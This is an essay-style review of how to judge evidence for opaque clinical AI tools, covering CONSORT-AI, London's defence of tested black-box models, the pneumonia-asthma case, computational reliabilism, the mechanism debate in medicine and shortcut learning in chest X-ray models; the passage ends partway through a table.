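The general checklists have changed since 2020. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (2025) presents a 30-item checklist with seven new items and a section on open science. The revisers drew on existing extensions for harms, outcomes and non-drug treatments, but the paper does not list the AI extension among them. *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* describes a similar revision of the checklist for trial protocols.

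CONSORT-AI still applies, because *CONSORT 2025 editable checklist* (Hopewell, 2025) recommends using the relevant extensions alongside the new list. But CONSORT-AI's numbering follows the old list. Its item on access to code is numbered 25 because it extended the old item 25, on funding, while item 25 in the new list is a table of participants' characteristics at the start of the trial.

Liu and colleagues left models that keep learning during use out of CONSORT-AI because they knew of no examples in healthcare, and they promised to monitor the need for updates. In April 2026, the EQUATOR Network's page *Reporting guidelines under development for clinical trials* listed CONSORT extensions for acupuncture, herbal harms and decentralized trials, among others, but no update to CONSORT-AI. A group could be working on one without having registered it. Ko and colleagues want a new extension for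 generative AI that would require researchers to report the full set of models, instructions and settings.

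## Why might good outcomes justify a tool that nobody can explain?

Doctors have long relied on treatments that nobody could explain. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued that doctors should judge opaque models as they judge such treatments, by testing whether they work. His argument is now an influential defence of using a model without knowing which features it responds to.

### London's argument

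London begins with why people expect experts to explain their decisions. A structural engineer can explain why a bridge needs a particular beam because engineers understand the forces and materials involved very well. Other people can then check the decision and hold the engineer to account. If doctors understood the body that well, it would be reasonable to demand that a model's output fit what they know.

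His first premise is that medical knowledge of causes is patchy. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilize mood for half a century, and its mechanism is still uncertain. Doctors' own reasoning can be opaque too. When a patient is older or sicker than the people in a trial, the doctor adjusts the treatment based on a sense of how such cases usually go, and may not be able to say where that sense came from.

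The second premise is that plausible theories have supported harmful practices. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A, which many expected to protect them. The researchers stopped the trial early because lung cancer and death were more common in this group than in the comparison group.

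London concludes that when knowledge of causes is this incomplete, testing whether something works matters more than explaining how it works. Suppose an opaque model finds 90 of 100 cancers and a simpler one finds 85, with equal numbers of false alarms. Choosing the simpler model means missing five more cancers. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" when there is no assurance that patients gain something else in return.

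The examples are good evidence that testing is necessary, but weaker evidence that it is sufficient. Radical mastectomy shows the danger of trusting an untested theory, which is a different mistake from trusting a well-tested tool that nobody understands. Aspirin is also an awkward example of trust based on trials, because doctors adopted it decades before the first modern randomized trials. The Russo-Williamson thesis, which is disputed, holds that a causal claim in medicine normally needs evidence of mechanism as well.

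### The conditions he attached

People who repeat London's argument often leave out his demanding conditions. Each model should have a list of the specific tasks for which researchers have validated it, much as a drug has approved uses, and regulators should discourage other uses. Developers should test it on several datasets that reflect the variety of real clinics, and look for the limits beyond which it stops working. Before clinics adopt it, a prospective trial should compare it with standard care on clinically meaningful endpoints. Afterwards, someone should keep auditing its accuracy as clinical conditions change.

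CADe in colonoscopy would have difficulty meeting these conditions today, despite dozens of randomized trials, because those trials measured adenomas and not cancers. The Taiwanese ECG alerts do much better on endpoints, since their trial measured deaths, but one trial can't cover the range of settings that London asks for. MASAI falls between the two. With its conditions included, London's argument would exclude some of the tools that people might use it to defend.

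### The asthma rule

The best-known test case for this debate is a large American project from the mid-1990s that tried to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project. The most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simpler statistical method. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor.

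The project also tried a less accurate method that produced rules people could read. According to one rule, patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. This pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) adds in a set of slides that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that lowered these patients' risk.

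The researchers found the rule that asthmatic patients are low risk in the readable system and inferred that the neural network must have learned it too, although London, like many others, writes that the network itself ranked these patients as low risk. They knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, such as removing asthma from the inputs, but they worried that the network might have learned other dangerous patterns that nobody would notice. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received intensive treatment, for instance, the network might recommend sending them home. The project instead chose logistic regression, which had also learned the asthma pattern but let the researchers see the weight on asthma and change it.

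Testing the network on patients kept out of training would not have exposed the problem. Those patients had received the same care, so rating asthmatics as low risk would have improved the network's score.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a model that is both readable and accurate. It gives each patient a score by adding separate contributions:

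score = baseline + f(age) + f(asthma) + … + f(age, cancer) + …

Each f is a curve or chart that a doctor can look at. Most cover one feature, and ten cover a pair. The chance of death is 1/(1 + e^−score), so a score of −2.2 means about 10%. If asthma added −0.5 (an invented figure) to that score, the estimated risk would fall to about 6%. A doctor who saw this could delete the asthma term and return the estimate to 10%.

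The new model had an AUC of 0.857, against 0.843 for logistic regression. It had learned the asthma pattern again, and its charts also showed lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspected that earlier and more aggressive care explained these patterns too. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, AAAS's summary of a talk on this work, the speaker believes the 1990s network had probably also learned the chest-pain pattern and a similar one for heart disease. Nobody knew at the time because the rule-based system had not produced rules about either.

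### Two lessons from one case

Caruana concludes that models for decisions like these should be readable, so that experts can find and repair such patterns. London argues instead that people should use a model only for the task they have validated it for. The asthma prediction was correct as a forecast of who would die under the usual care, and a hospital could use it to find patients who might benefit from more care than they usually get. It was wrong only as an estimate of who could safely go without treatment. London also worries that readable models encourage people to mistake a plausible association for a cause they can act on.

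Supporters and critics of opaque models disagree less than their slogans suggest. *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022), a set of slides, describes the original model as "correct for actuarial use" and suitable for health insurers, but in need of repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

London is right that the fault lay in the proposed use, and that a careful person could have spotted it without inspecting the model by asking what care the patients in the data had received. But that question alone doesn't identify the patients in danger, because all of them had received some treatment. People looked at asthma in particular because of the readable rule.

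A trial of the network as a triage tool might have missed the danger. Suppose that 500 of every 10,000 patients have asthma, and that the tool raises the death rate among them from 5% to 15% but lowers it among the other patients from 11% to 10%. The tool would cause 50 deaths among asthmatics and prevent 95 among the others, so a large enough trial would favour it. Separate results for asthmatics would expose the harm, but only if someone thought to check them.

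### Computational reliabilism

London gives reasons to rely on tested models, but no general theory of when someone is entitled to believe an output. The philosopher Juan Durán and his colleagues have developed one, called computational reliabilism. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán (2025) defines it as the view that a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if and only if a reliable algorithm produced it. A reliable algorithm produces true outputs most of the time, where "true" means adequate for the purpose at hand. It must also tend to get the right answer across an appropriate range of cases, so a good record so far is not enough.

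People can't observe that tendency directly, so they need what Durán calls reliability indicators. He compares them with our grounds for trusting a microscope, which include the laws of optics behind its design, the skill of its users and a scientific community able to challenge what they claim to see. For algorithms he distinguishes three types:

- **Technical performance:** This includes accuracy, error rates, tests on unfamiliar data and the past success of the methods used.
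- **Scientific practice:** Experts should have built relevant knowledge into the algorithm, and its categories should fit what the science has established.
- **Social scrutiny:** Other people should have tested, debated and tried to replicate the results.

Randomized trials could supply evidence of the first and third types. Computational reliabilism therefore relies on more than trials, and good trial results alone might not satisfy it.

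Durán's main example of why accuracy isn't enough is a network meant to identify criminals from photographs of their faces. In 2016 two computer scientists trained it on about 1,850 photos and reported an AUC of 0.95. When they assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that it hadn't just memorized the photos. Durán still denies that its outputs justify calling anyone a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social circumstances that the network didn't take into account.

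That verdict is surely right, but it fits poorly with his definition, because a network that really sorted new faces correctly most of the time would seem to count as reliable. Durán suspects that the network would fail on a larger and more varied set of faces, and he could reply with that, but then the fault is ordinary inaccuracy. The example also applies poorly to cancer screening, where a biopsy can establish whether the label is correct.

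The theory can apply to people working with a model as well as to the model alone. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity, in which people and an AI do better together than either does alone, as another indicator of reliability. The GPT-4 trial would count against the reliability of physicians working with the model, since the model scored higher alone than physicians did with access to it.

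Durán admits that he has no complete account of which indicators matter in a given case or how to weigh them when they conflict, which is a serious gap. In Transpara's case, a large trial supports the workflow, but the experiment with the artificial breast raises doubts about how consistent the scores are. A radiologist could fully accept computational reliabilism and still not know how much that experiment should reduce her confidence.

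### Drug testing as a source of method

In *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?*, Ratti and Zuchowski (2026) try to make London's comparison of models with drugs more useful. They treat drug testing as a "generative analogy", one that suggests a research method, rather than arguing that whatever makes opaque drugs trustworthy must make opaque models trustworthy too. Their example is the physicist George Gamow, who treated the link between DNA and proteins as a code-breaking problem. The comparison gave biologists a way to investigate DNA, although it didn't prove anything about it.

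A drug on its own is not a treatment, because it helps patients only at certain doses, for certain people and in certain circumstances. Drug development consists largely of finding out which ones. London and Jonathan Kimmelman call this organized information an "intervention ensemble", and Ratti and Zuchowski adapt the idea to AI as a "learning ensemble" with three parts. The first is a record of the circumstances in which developers built and tested the tool, including the data, equipment and intended users. The second is how well the tool performed and why the developers chose the measures they used. The third is what the output is for, with evidence that it can serve that purpose.

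They place the asthma case under the last part. The model predicted deaths under usual care, so its predictions couldn't be used to decide who needed care. They thought the remedy was to document what the data represented, not to choose a simpler model.

Ratti and Zuchowski also distinguish reliability in the original setting from reliability in a new one. MASAI is evidence that AI-supported reading worked at one unit with one brand of mammography machine. A hospital elsewhere needs a further argument that its circumstances fall within the same limits. They compare this to a doctor's judgement that a patient is similar enough to the people in a drug trial.

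Such checks can expose errors without anyone examining a model's inner workings, as a study of microbes in tumours shows. In 2020 researchers reported that models could distinguish tumours from normal tissue by traces of microbial DNA, across 32 types of cancer, with an accuracy of 95% to 100%. A second team showed in 2023 that the result was invalid. Databases of microbial DNA contain mislabelled human sequences, so some of the DNA counted as microbial was probably human. Some of the species the models relied on live in extreme environments and had never been found in people, which gave anyone who knew the biology reason to distrust the result despite its high accuracy.

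But these critics knew which microbes the models were using. An opaque image model may provide no such list to compare with existing knowledge. Ratti and Zuchowski describe transparency as redundant, yet they also recommend explanation tools that can flag when a model uses irrelevant pixels. They therefore concede that some knowledge of a model's features is useful, even if a complete explanation is unnecessary.

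### How far is a model like a drug?

Much of the case for trusting opaque models rests on this comparison, which holds better on some points than on others.

Old evidence about a drug like aspirin still applies because a tablet made today contains the same molecule as one made fifty years ago. But Transpara has changed since the MASAI trial, and a new version can respond differently to the same image. Some developers also keep retraining their models on new data. The trial evidence is about the version the researchers tested, so applying it to a later version requires a further argument.

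Even when nobody knows how a drug works, chemists know its structure, and toxicologists can give rising doses to cells and animals to see what it damages. Opaque models have no established equivalent. Engineers can inspect every weight, but they have no general theory linking patterns of weights to kinds of harm, whereas chemists can sometimes predict toxicity from a drug's structure. Structural knowledge and toxicity tests give drugs only a limited advantage, though. London points out that animal and laboratory studies predict effects in people unreliably, and that about nine in ten drugs that enter development are never approved.

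Inputs differ too. A 100 mg dose is the same in every hospital, whereas a mammogram depends on the machine, its settings and the manufacturer's image processing. Ratti and Zuchowski add that computer hardware can deteriorate without anyone noticing. Patients' bodies also vary, and a drug that is safe for most people can harm someone with failing kidneys. But doctors often know which differences matter for a drug because they understand how the body absorbs and removes it, while they may not know which differences between images matter for an opaque model.

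Most clinical AI tools help only if a clinician responds well to their output, whereas a drug acts on the body once the patient has taken it. A change of staff can therefore alter an AI tool's effect.

AI models are easier to experiment on than drugs. Researchers can run a model on a million stored images without risk to anyone, then change one detail and run it again, whereas they can't undo a drug's effects on a patient and try a different dose. So it is fair to expect more testing of a model than of a drug before a trial, and it is harder to excuse not knowing how the model behaves.

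The comparison therefore supports trusting a particular version of a tool for a particular task in settings like those of the trial. It gives much less support for trusting the tool in the open-ended way people now trust aspirin.

### The case for models people can read

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard respond to London's argument. They accept that opaque models could benefit patients, but deny that accuracy should always come first.

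Their main objection is that an accurate model helps nobody if clinicians misread its outputs or ignore them. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when following it would give better results. This aversion is more common when users find the algorithm opaque. A less accurate model that clinicians understand could therefore help patients more than a more accurate but opaque one.

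This is a strong objection to choosing models by accuracy alone, but London also asked for trials against standard care on clinically meaningful endpoints. If doctors ignore an opaque tool, such a trial should find little or no benefit. The ECG alerts seem to have saved lives, although the physicians who received them couldn't have known what the software had detected. The objection still shows that standard care may be the wrong comparison. A trial could compare an opaque tool with a readable one, and the readable one might lead to better outcomes despite its lower accuracy.

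Hatherley and colleagues also question whether readable models have to be less accurate. They cite the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who calls the trade-off a myth, especially for data made up of meaningful items such as age or blood pressure. She would bar opaque models from high-stakes decisions unless their developers show that no readable model can match them. Caruana and colleagues' results support her claim about this kind of data. In predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, their readable model had an AUC of 0.7833 and the best opaque model had 0.7835.

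Readable models are harder to build for images. The pneumonia model is readable because its inputs, such as asthma and age, mean something to a doctor, but a curve showing how risk varies with the brightness of one pixel would not. Rudin points to image networks with built-in constraints that make them easier to interpret with little loss of accuracy, so the problem may be solvable, but we can't assume that every image tool has a readable equivalent.

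A model's size also limits how much of it people can read. The hospital-return model had more than 4,000 terms, and Caruana and colleagues illustrated it with the six most influential terms for each of three patients. A doctor could check those six but could hardly search the whole model for another rule like the one about asthma.

*The Allure of Simplicity* also favours using models that are readable by design over relying on reliabilism or on explanations added afterwards, whose reliability is disputed. It objects to opacity on practical grounds, because opacity can make it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings and that clinicians use it well. On that view, a readable model is worth having even if the opaque one has passed its trial.

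Hatherley and colleagues cite a study of citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and deliberate. Participants were less likely to put explanations ahead of accuracy in healthcare than in other fields.

### Which process has to be reliable?

Reliabilists also face what epistemologists call the generality problem. People can describe the process behind any output more or less broadly, and the reliability of that process depends on the description they choose.

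For the woman whose mammogram scored 4, the relevant process could be Transpara 1.7.0 scoring any mammogram, or only mammograms of dense breasts taken on her hospital's machine. It could also be the whole human-AI workflow, including the radiologist who read her exam knowing the score was low. Suppose the program gives a low score to 10% of all cancers but to 30% of those in dense breasts. If her breasts are dense, the 10% figure is too reassuring. A description narrow enough to fit only her image would make the process either always right or always wrong, and "reliable" would no longer mean anything useful.

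London would define the process by the validated task, and Ratti and Zuchowski would define it by the tool's documented limits. Both approaches are sensible for a hospital deciding whether to adopt the tool, because the trial randomized women to a specific workflow. But both still require a decision about which differences between patients and settings should count as limits.

A trial can rarely test every combination of equipment and patient characteristics. Five types of scanner, four levels of breast density and three age groups make 60 combinations. A trial that recorded 420 cancers, about as many as in MASAI's AI group, would have seven per combination if they were spread evenly. If screening found five of the seven in one combination and four in another, nobody could tell whether the difference was real. If researchers knew that the model responded to density but not to scanner type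 or age, they could instead compare four groups of about 105 cancers.

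## Does establishing that a tool works also require evidence of mechanism?

Knowing what a model responds to would help a hospital decide where to rely on it. The philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson go further. They hold that, in medicine generally, researchers normally haven't established that a treatment works until they have also established that some mechanism connects it with its effect. On that view, a good trial of an opaque tool might not be enough to show that the tool works, although the mechanism they require need not be the one inside the model.

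### What the thesis requires

Williamson (2019), in *Establishing causal claims in medicine*, restates the thesis that he and Russo first published in 2007. To establish that A causes B, researchers normally need to establish two things:

- A and B are appropriately correlated.
- Some mechanism explains cases of B in terms of A and can account for the correlation.

A and B are "appropriately correlated" if they are still associated after researchers account for potential confounders, C, other factors that might explain the association, so that P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | C). In MASAI, for example, A could be AI-supported reading, B a cancer found at screening, and C the woman's age. A mechanism can be a system of organized parts, such as the heart pumping blood, or a process that carries a signal, such as a pacemaker's pulse travelling along its lead.

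In the sense used here, researchers have established a claim only when they can be highly confident that it is true and that further evidence won't overturn it. A health service can still act before then as a precaution, if acting has little downside or waiting is dangerous.

The thesis is about how people establish causes. The EBM+ researchers at the University of Kent point out that even if we need evidence of correlations and mechanisms to find causes, it doesn't follow that causation consists of them. The thesis also requires researchers to establish only that a mechanism exists, and working out its details is just one way to do that.

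Williamson includes "normally" partly because no actual mechanism can lead to an absence. His example is a treatment that causes the absence of a blood clot. Preventing a death from cancer also produces an absence, so the exception is broader than it seems. Defenders of the thesis could talk about earlier operations instead of prevented deaths, but Williamson leaves open how to adapt the thesis to such cases.

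His main argument is that a correlation can have many explanations besides causation, including confounding, biased measurement and chance. Two things can also increase over the same period for unrelated reasons, as coeliac disease and HIV have. If A causes B, some mechanism must link them, so establishing the cause means establishing the mechanism too. For instance, when the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) reviewed mobile phones, two large studies had found a correlation between the heaviest use and certain cancers, but the evidence of a mechanism was weak, and the agency considered chance or bias the most likely explanation.

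The phone studies were not randomized, though. Random assignment in a large trial makes confounding unlikely, so the argument is weaker for such trials.

### How EBM+ differs from orthodox evidence-based medicine

The founders of evidence-based medicine wanted doctors to rely less on expert opinion and on theories about the body, which had supported useless and harmful treatments. Their followers rank evidence by the type of study that produced it. The Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine's 2011 ranking puts "mechanism-based reasoning" at the lowest level. One American teaching pyramid puts animal and laboratory research below opinions.

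Supporters of EBM+ want reviewers to assess mechanistic studies as systematically as trials and give both equal standing. Reviewers divide a proposed mechanism into links, collect studies of each link, judge the studies' risk of bias, and rate how well they support the link.

*Can Evidential Pluralism mitigate bias and motivated reasoning?* (Jones, Trofimov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the method with a review of laws requiring face masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. The proposed mechanism was that the laws led more people to wear masks, and that masks reduced infections. The reviewers considered the effect of masks on infections established, but the effect of the laws on mask-wearing only "provisionally established", because the studies came from too few countries. A proposed mechanism is only as well established as its weakest part, so they rated the whole mechanism as provisional.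 They then added studies that directly compared infections with and without such laws, and concluded that the laws worked.

IARC has used a similar approach for years. Separate groups of experts rate the human, animal and mechanistic studies, and a fixed table converts their ratings into an overall classification. Williamson uses aristolochic acid, a compound in some Chinese herbs, to show how this can change the outcome. In 2002, IARC rated the human evidence on the acid itself as "limited" and did not consider it an established cause of cancer. Some years later, the human evidence was still limited, but the mechanistic evidence had become strong, and IARC concluded that the acid causes cancer. A reviewer who ranked mechanistic evidence last would have had little reason to change the classification.

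### When trials are enough on their own

The philosopher Jeremy Howick objects that doctors have accepted some treatments based on clinical studies alone, including aspirin for pain, general anaesthesia and deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease. Nobody knew the mechanisms at the time, and some remain unknown.

Williamson doubts that these examples are as clear as Howick suggests, partly because aspirin and anaesthesia came before systematic trials. But he accepts the general point that clinical studies can sometimes establish a cause without help, and sets out when this can happen:

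- There are enough independent studies of good quality, enough of them agree, and the effect is large enough.
- Researchers can rule out lucky findings from testing many outcomes, trends that merely coincide, and links that aren't causal, such as two names for one disease.
- No other evidence suggests that a suitable mechanism is lacking.

If all these conditions hold, the only explanations left are that A causes B or that B causes A, and either would involve a mechanism. The order of events usually rules out B causing A. The studies have then shown that a mechanism exists, although nobody knows what it is.

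This fits the thesis, which requires researchers to establish two facts but not to carry out two kinds of study. One set of trials can supply evidence for both facts, so Howick's examples would refute the thesis only if trials could provide evidence of correlation alone.

Williamson thinks researchers can very rarely meet these conditions, but the trials of CADe come close for the claim that it helps doctors find adenomas. There are dozens of these trials, and doctors plainly had the software before they found the adenomas. The main doubt is whether the trials were independent enough, since a handful of groups ran many of them. MASAI is a single trial, so it would need more support from other evidence.

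The thesis can disagree with orthodox evidence-based medicine even if trials can show that a mechanism exists. Williamson illustrates this with a deliberately absurd trial from 2001. The trial randomized patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections between 1990 and 1996, and in 2000 someone said a prayer for one group. The patients in that group turned out to have had shorter fevers and hospital stays. Nobody should conclude that the prayer worked, because what we know about physics counts against a mechanism that runs backwards in time. There is no comparable evidence against a mechanism for AI-supported screening, and one is easy to imagine.

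### Three candidate mechanisms in AI-supported screening

Few philosophers seem to have applied the thesis or EBM+ to machine learning. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, considers the related question of when doctors may use opaque output. *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, an earlier draft of Ratti and Zuchowski's paper on drug testing, mentions in a footnote that some scholars want to give mechanisms more weight, but doesn't take up the idea. What follows therefore extends the thesis to machine learning, which neither Russo nor Williamson has done, and they might not accept the extension.

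At least three mechanisms could be the relevant one in AI-supported screening:

- the care pathway, in which the program flags an exam, radiologists recall the woman, a biopsy confirms cancer and treatment starts earlier
- the link between the disease and its visible signs, such as the lines that radiate from some tumours
- the computation inside the model, which turns an image into a score

MASAI provides evidence about most of the care pathway.

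| Link in the care pathway | Evidence from MASAI |
|---|---|
| The score determines how many radiologists read the exam | The trial's design guaranteed this, except when the software failed |
| Radiologists find more cancers | 76 more cancers, with only 7 more false positives |
| Women with dangerous cancers have treatment earlier | 21 more cancers of the more aggressive subtypes found at screening, and 16 fewer between screenings |
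| Women live longer or avoid serious illness | The trial has not shown this |

If we apply the weakest-part rule from the mask review, the verdict depends on which causal claim we are assessing. The evidence is good for the claim that AI-supported reading finds more cancers, because that claim needs only the first two links. The claim that it makes women live longer needs all four, and the last is plausible at best.

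The Taiwanese ECG trial has the opposite pattern. It provides direct evidence about deaths, the end of the pathway, but the only known intermediate step is that flagged patients received more intensive care.

Even so, the finding about intensive care counts as mechanistic evidence. Fiorentino and Dammann, whose paper the University of Kent summarizes, point out that the same association can be evidence of two kinds. The association between alerts and intensive care is difference-making evidence for the claim that alerts change what doctors do, and mechanistic evidence for the claim that alerts save lives. Trials can therefore provide a lot of mechanistic evidence if researchers record the steps between the software's output and the patient's outcome.

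The evidence for the link between disease and visible signs varies more from tool to tool. It is strongest in colonoscopy, where a doctor can look at the growth the software marked, remove it and send it to a laboratory. Radiologists also understand several signs of breast cancer well, although this doesn't show that Transpara relies on them. For the ECG alerts, the link remains unexplained.

Nobody doubts that an opaque model performs a computation, but the details of that computation are practically unknown. If the thesis required knowing a mechanism in detail, opaque models would not meet it, and neither would many drugs. Ratti and Zuchowski note that a drug's mechanism can involve millions of entities and activities, which may make it as hard to understand as a large model.

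### Is the care pathway enough?

If the care pathway is the relevant mechanism, researchers could satisfy the thesis without examining the model's internal computation. The best argument for this reading starts from what the trials tested. In MASAI, the intervention was a workflow and the outcome was the number of cancers found. The mechanism connecting them is a sequence of events in a clinic, and the model's computation is one part of it. Every account of a mechanism leaves some parts unexplained. For example, a doctor can explain how a pacemaker helps a patient without describing the physics of its battery.

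Williamson himself quotes with approval the philosopher Francesco Guala's remark that "large parts of the mechanism can be 'black boxed'". Guala was writing about experiments on auctions for oil leases, and he allowed this only if there is good reason to believe that the unexplained parts are present in the same way in the experiment and in the setting where people want to use its results.

A critic could object that recalls and biopsies explain how a flagged exam leads to a diagnosis, but not why the program flags the exams of women who have cancer. The thesis requires a mechanism that can account for the correlation. That mechanism would have to include how the program selects exams, because a second radiologist assigned to exams at random would presumably have found far fewer extra cancers.

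Suppose a dog trained to smell cancer on women's breath, rather than a program, had chosen which exams got a second reader, and a large trial had found more cancers as a result. We would know the steps from the dog's signal to a biopsy. We would also know that the dog's choices tracked cancer, because most of the cancers would be in the exams it had picked. It would be strange to deny that using the dog had found more cancers just because nobody knew which chemical it was smelling. MASAI provides the same kind of evidence, since most of the cancers found were in exams the program scored 10.

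The dog example also shows where the critic has a point. Before sending the dog to another hospital, we would want to know whether it was smelling the cancer or something else, such as a disinfectant used in the clinic that the sickest women had already visited. Establishing a claim requires confidence that later evidence won't overturn it. If we don't know which feature the dog or program is detecting, new findings could easily overturn a general claim about dogs or programs. The care pathway is therefore enough to support the claim that this workflow found more cancers in this trial, but not the claim that the program's score reliably indicates cancer wherever people use it.

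How much more we need to know about a tool probably depends on how much harm a mistake could do. Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, argues that a greater risk from error raises the standard both for testing a model against the world and for making it transparent. She is writing about models that scientists use to explain and understand phenomena, but her reasoning seems to apply to clinical tools too. For example, a program that determines whether an exam gets one reader or two needs less scrutiny than one that determines whether anyone reads it.

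Even on the pathway reading, the thesis is hard to satisfy for CADe, because the evidence that finding more small adenomas prevents cancer is weak. The most important gap in the mechanistic evidence is therefore in the biology of small polyps, and explaining the software's computation wouldn't fill it.

Judging AI as doctors judge other treatments also doesn't settle how much mechanistic evidence to require. *The Allure of Simplicity* describes the case for doing so as a "consistency argument": if medicine tolerates opacity in other interventions, it should tolerate some in models too. But a stricter standard for both would also be consistent. If supporters of EBM+ are right, reviewers should ask for more mechanistic evidence about drugs and models alike.

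### Do past discoveries support the thesis?

Smoking is the most difficult historical case for the thesis. Many people would say that studies comparing smokers with non-smokers had established by 1976 at the latest that smoking causes lung cancer. In Britain, the Royal College of Physicians had already called smoking a cause in 1962 and proposed restrictions on it. Yet the philosopher Donald Gillies argues that the mechanism was still only plausible in 1976. Scientists knew that smoke contained many chemicals and that some chemicals cause tumours, but they hadn't confirmed how smoking led to lung cancer.

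Defenders can reply that the studies themselves showed that some mechanism existed, as in Williamson's account of trials. That is possible, but it makes the thesis hard to test, because any convincing set of studies would then count as evidence of a mechanism. Gillies prefers a weaker thesis, in which researchers must establish the correlation but need only show that a mechanism is plausible. AI-supported screening would easily meet that standard.

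Russo and Williamson also defended their thesis by arguing that doctors use causes to explain illness, and that explaining an illness means pointing to a mechanism that really exists. This argument doesn't support the weaker version of the thesis, which requires only a plausible mechanism to establish a cause.

Other cases can be read in conflicting ways. In the 19th century, doctors found that handwashing reduced childbed fever, an infection that killed many women after birth. Russo and Williamson say that nobody had established this until a mechanism was known. Alex Broadbent, another philosopher, thinks the evidence was good enough before then. Both sides agree on roughly what happened but disagree about when the evidence became sufficient, so history alone is unlikely to settle the matter.

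Cases in which mechanistic reasoning misled doctors are easier to interpret. Howick lists bloodletting, putting babies to sleep on their stomachs, and drugs for irregular heartbeats. They show that a plausible mechanism isn't enough on its own, which the thesis also implies. Even the case for parachutes, a favourite example of something nobody needs to test in a trial, doesn't rest on mechanism alone, because people have seen what happens to those who fall with and without one.

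### Do mechanistic studies invite bias?

Some critics think EBM+ would bring back the problems that evidence-based medicine was meant to solve. Jones, Williamson and colleagues collect their objections. Miriam Solomon warns that accounts of mechanisms are usually incomplete but seem complete because they make a good story. Mattia Andreoletti and David Teira argue that a simple rule, such as approving a drug after two positive trials, is harder to manipulate than a standard that requires judgement.

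Howick worries about companies' financial interests. He thinks they would welcome a greater role for evidence of mechanism because it would help them win approval on surrogate endpoints. The Alzheimer's drug aducanumab is a recent example of this risk. American regulators gave it accelerated approval largely on mechanistic evidence, and its manufacturer later abandoned it.

Jones and colleagues first reply that "mechanistic study" isn't a type of study design. Some mechanistic studies are randomized trials, so it makes no sense to rank all of them below trials. Reviewers can judge each study with a tool suited to its design, such as PROBAST+AI for prediction models, and can develop new tools where none exist.

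They also argue that reviewers who must consider every relevant study have less opportunity to cherry-pick. Different designs tend to have different biases, so agreement between them is reassuring. For example, a survey about mask-wearing may be biased by faulty memories and a comparison of regions by confounding, but the same error is unlikely to affect both. Fixed procedures like IARC's, with declared interests and outside observers, limit any one expert's influence.

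The point about study designs is right, and the one about independent biases is persuasive when the biases are independent. The further claim that the approach sets a higher standard for accepting a treatment is only partly true. Requiring evidence of mechanism on top of good trials does raise the standard. But in the case of aristolochic acid, strong mechanistic evidence made up for limited human studies, and a company could try to use the same reasoning to defend a weak product.

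The mask review doesn't fully remove the worry about judgement either. A Cochrane review of 18 trials had found that masks made little or no difference. The EBM+ reviewers considered that result inconclusive because the trials had serious flaws, and they gave more weight to other studies. They may well have been right, but they hadn't searched the literature systematically, and both of them wrote the 2026 reply with two others.

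For CADe, careful grading would work against the manufacturers. A reviewer who rated each link in the mechanism would lower the rating for the whole because small polyps seldom become cancer.

Jones and colleagues add that mechanistic studies may be less influenced by financial interests, since they are more often free of industry funding. That may not hold for commercial AI, because the company that sells a model also controls access to its weights and training data. Independent researchers can test the finished product, as the team with the artificial breast did, but they need the company's cooperation to examine its internals.

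## Can a trial reveal that a model relies on the wrong features?

A randomized trial can reveal that a model relies on the wrong features only if those features lead to disappointing results during the trial. If a shortcut works well at the trial's hospitals, patients there can benefit just as they would from a model that detects the disease, and the trial's results will favour the tool. The best-documented shortcuts were found in tests on stored chest X-rays, most of them several years old.

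### Recognizing the hospital instead of the disease

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the US National Institutes of Health and a network of hospitals in Indiana. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with about 1% of the others. Most of the Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. The researchers' software also labelled a Mount Sinai image as pneumonia whenever the radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

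A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the two combined. Its AUC was 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The combined test was easier because a network could do well just by giving Mount Sinai images higher scores. Ranking patients by hospital alone, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861.

The researchers trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. A metal token that staff place in the corner of the image helped, but most parts of an NIH image were enough on their own.

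This showed that a network could recognize the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network was doing so. To test whether it did, Zech and colleagues drew 10,000 patients from each hospital, kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%, and varied how unevenly the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in the training data | AUC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
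|---|---|---|
| 5% at both hospitals | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% at Mount Sinai, 1% at the NIH | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% at Mount Sinai, 0.1% at the NIH | 0.899 | 0.641 |

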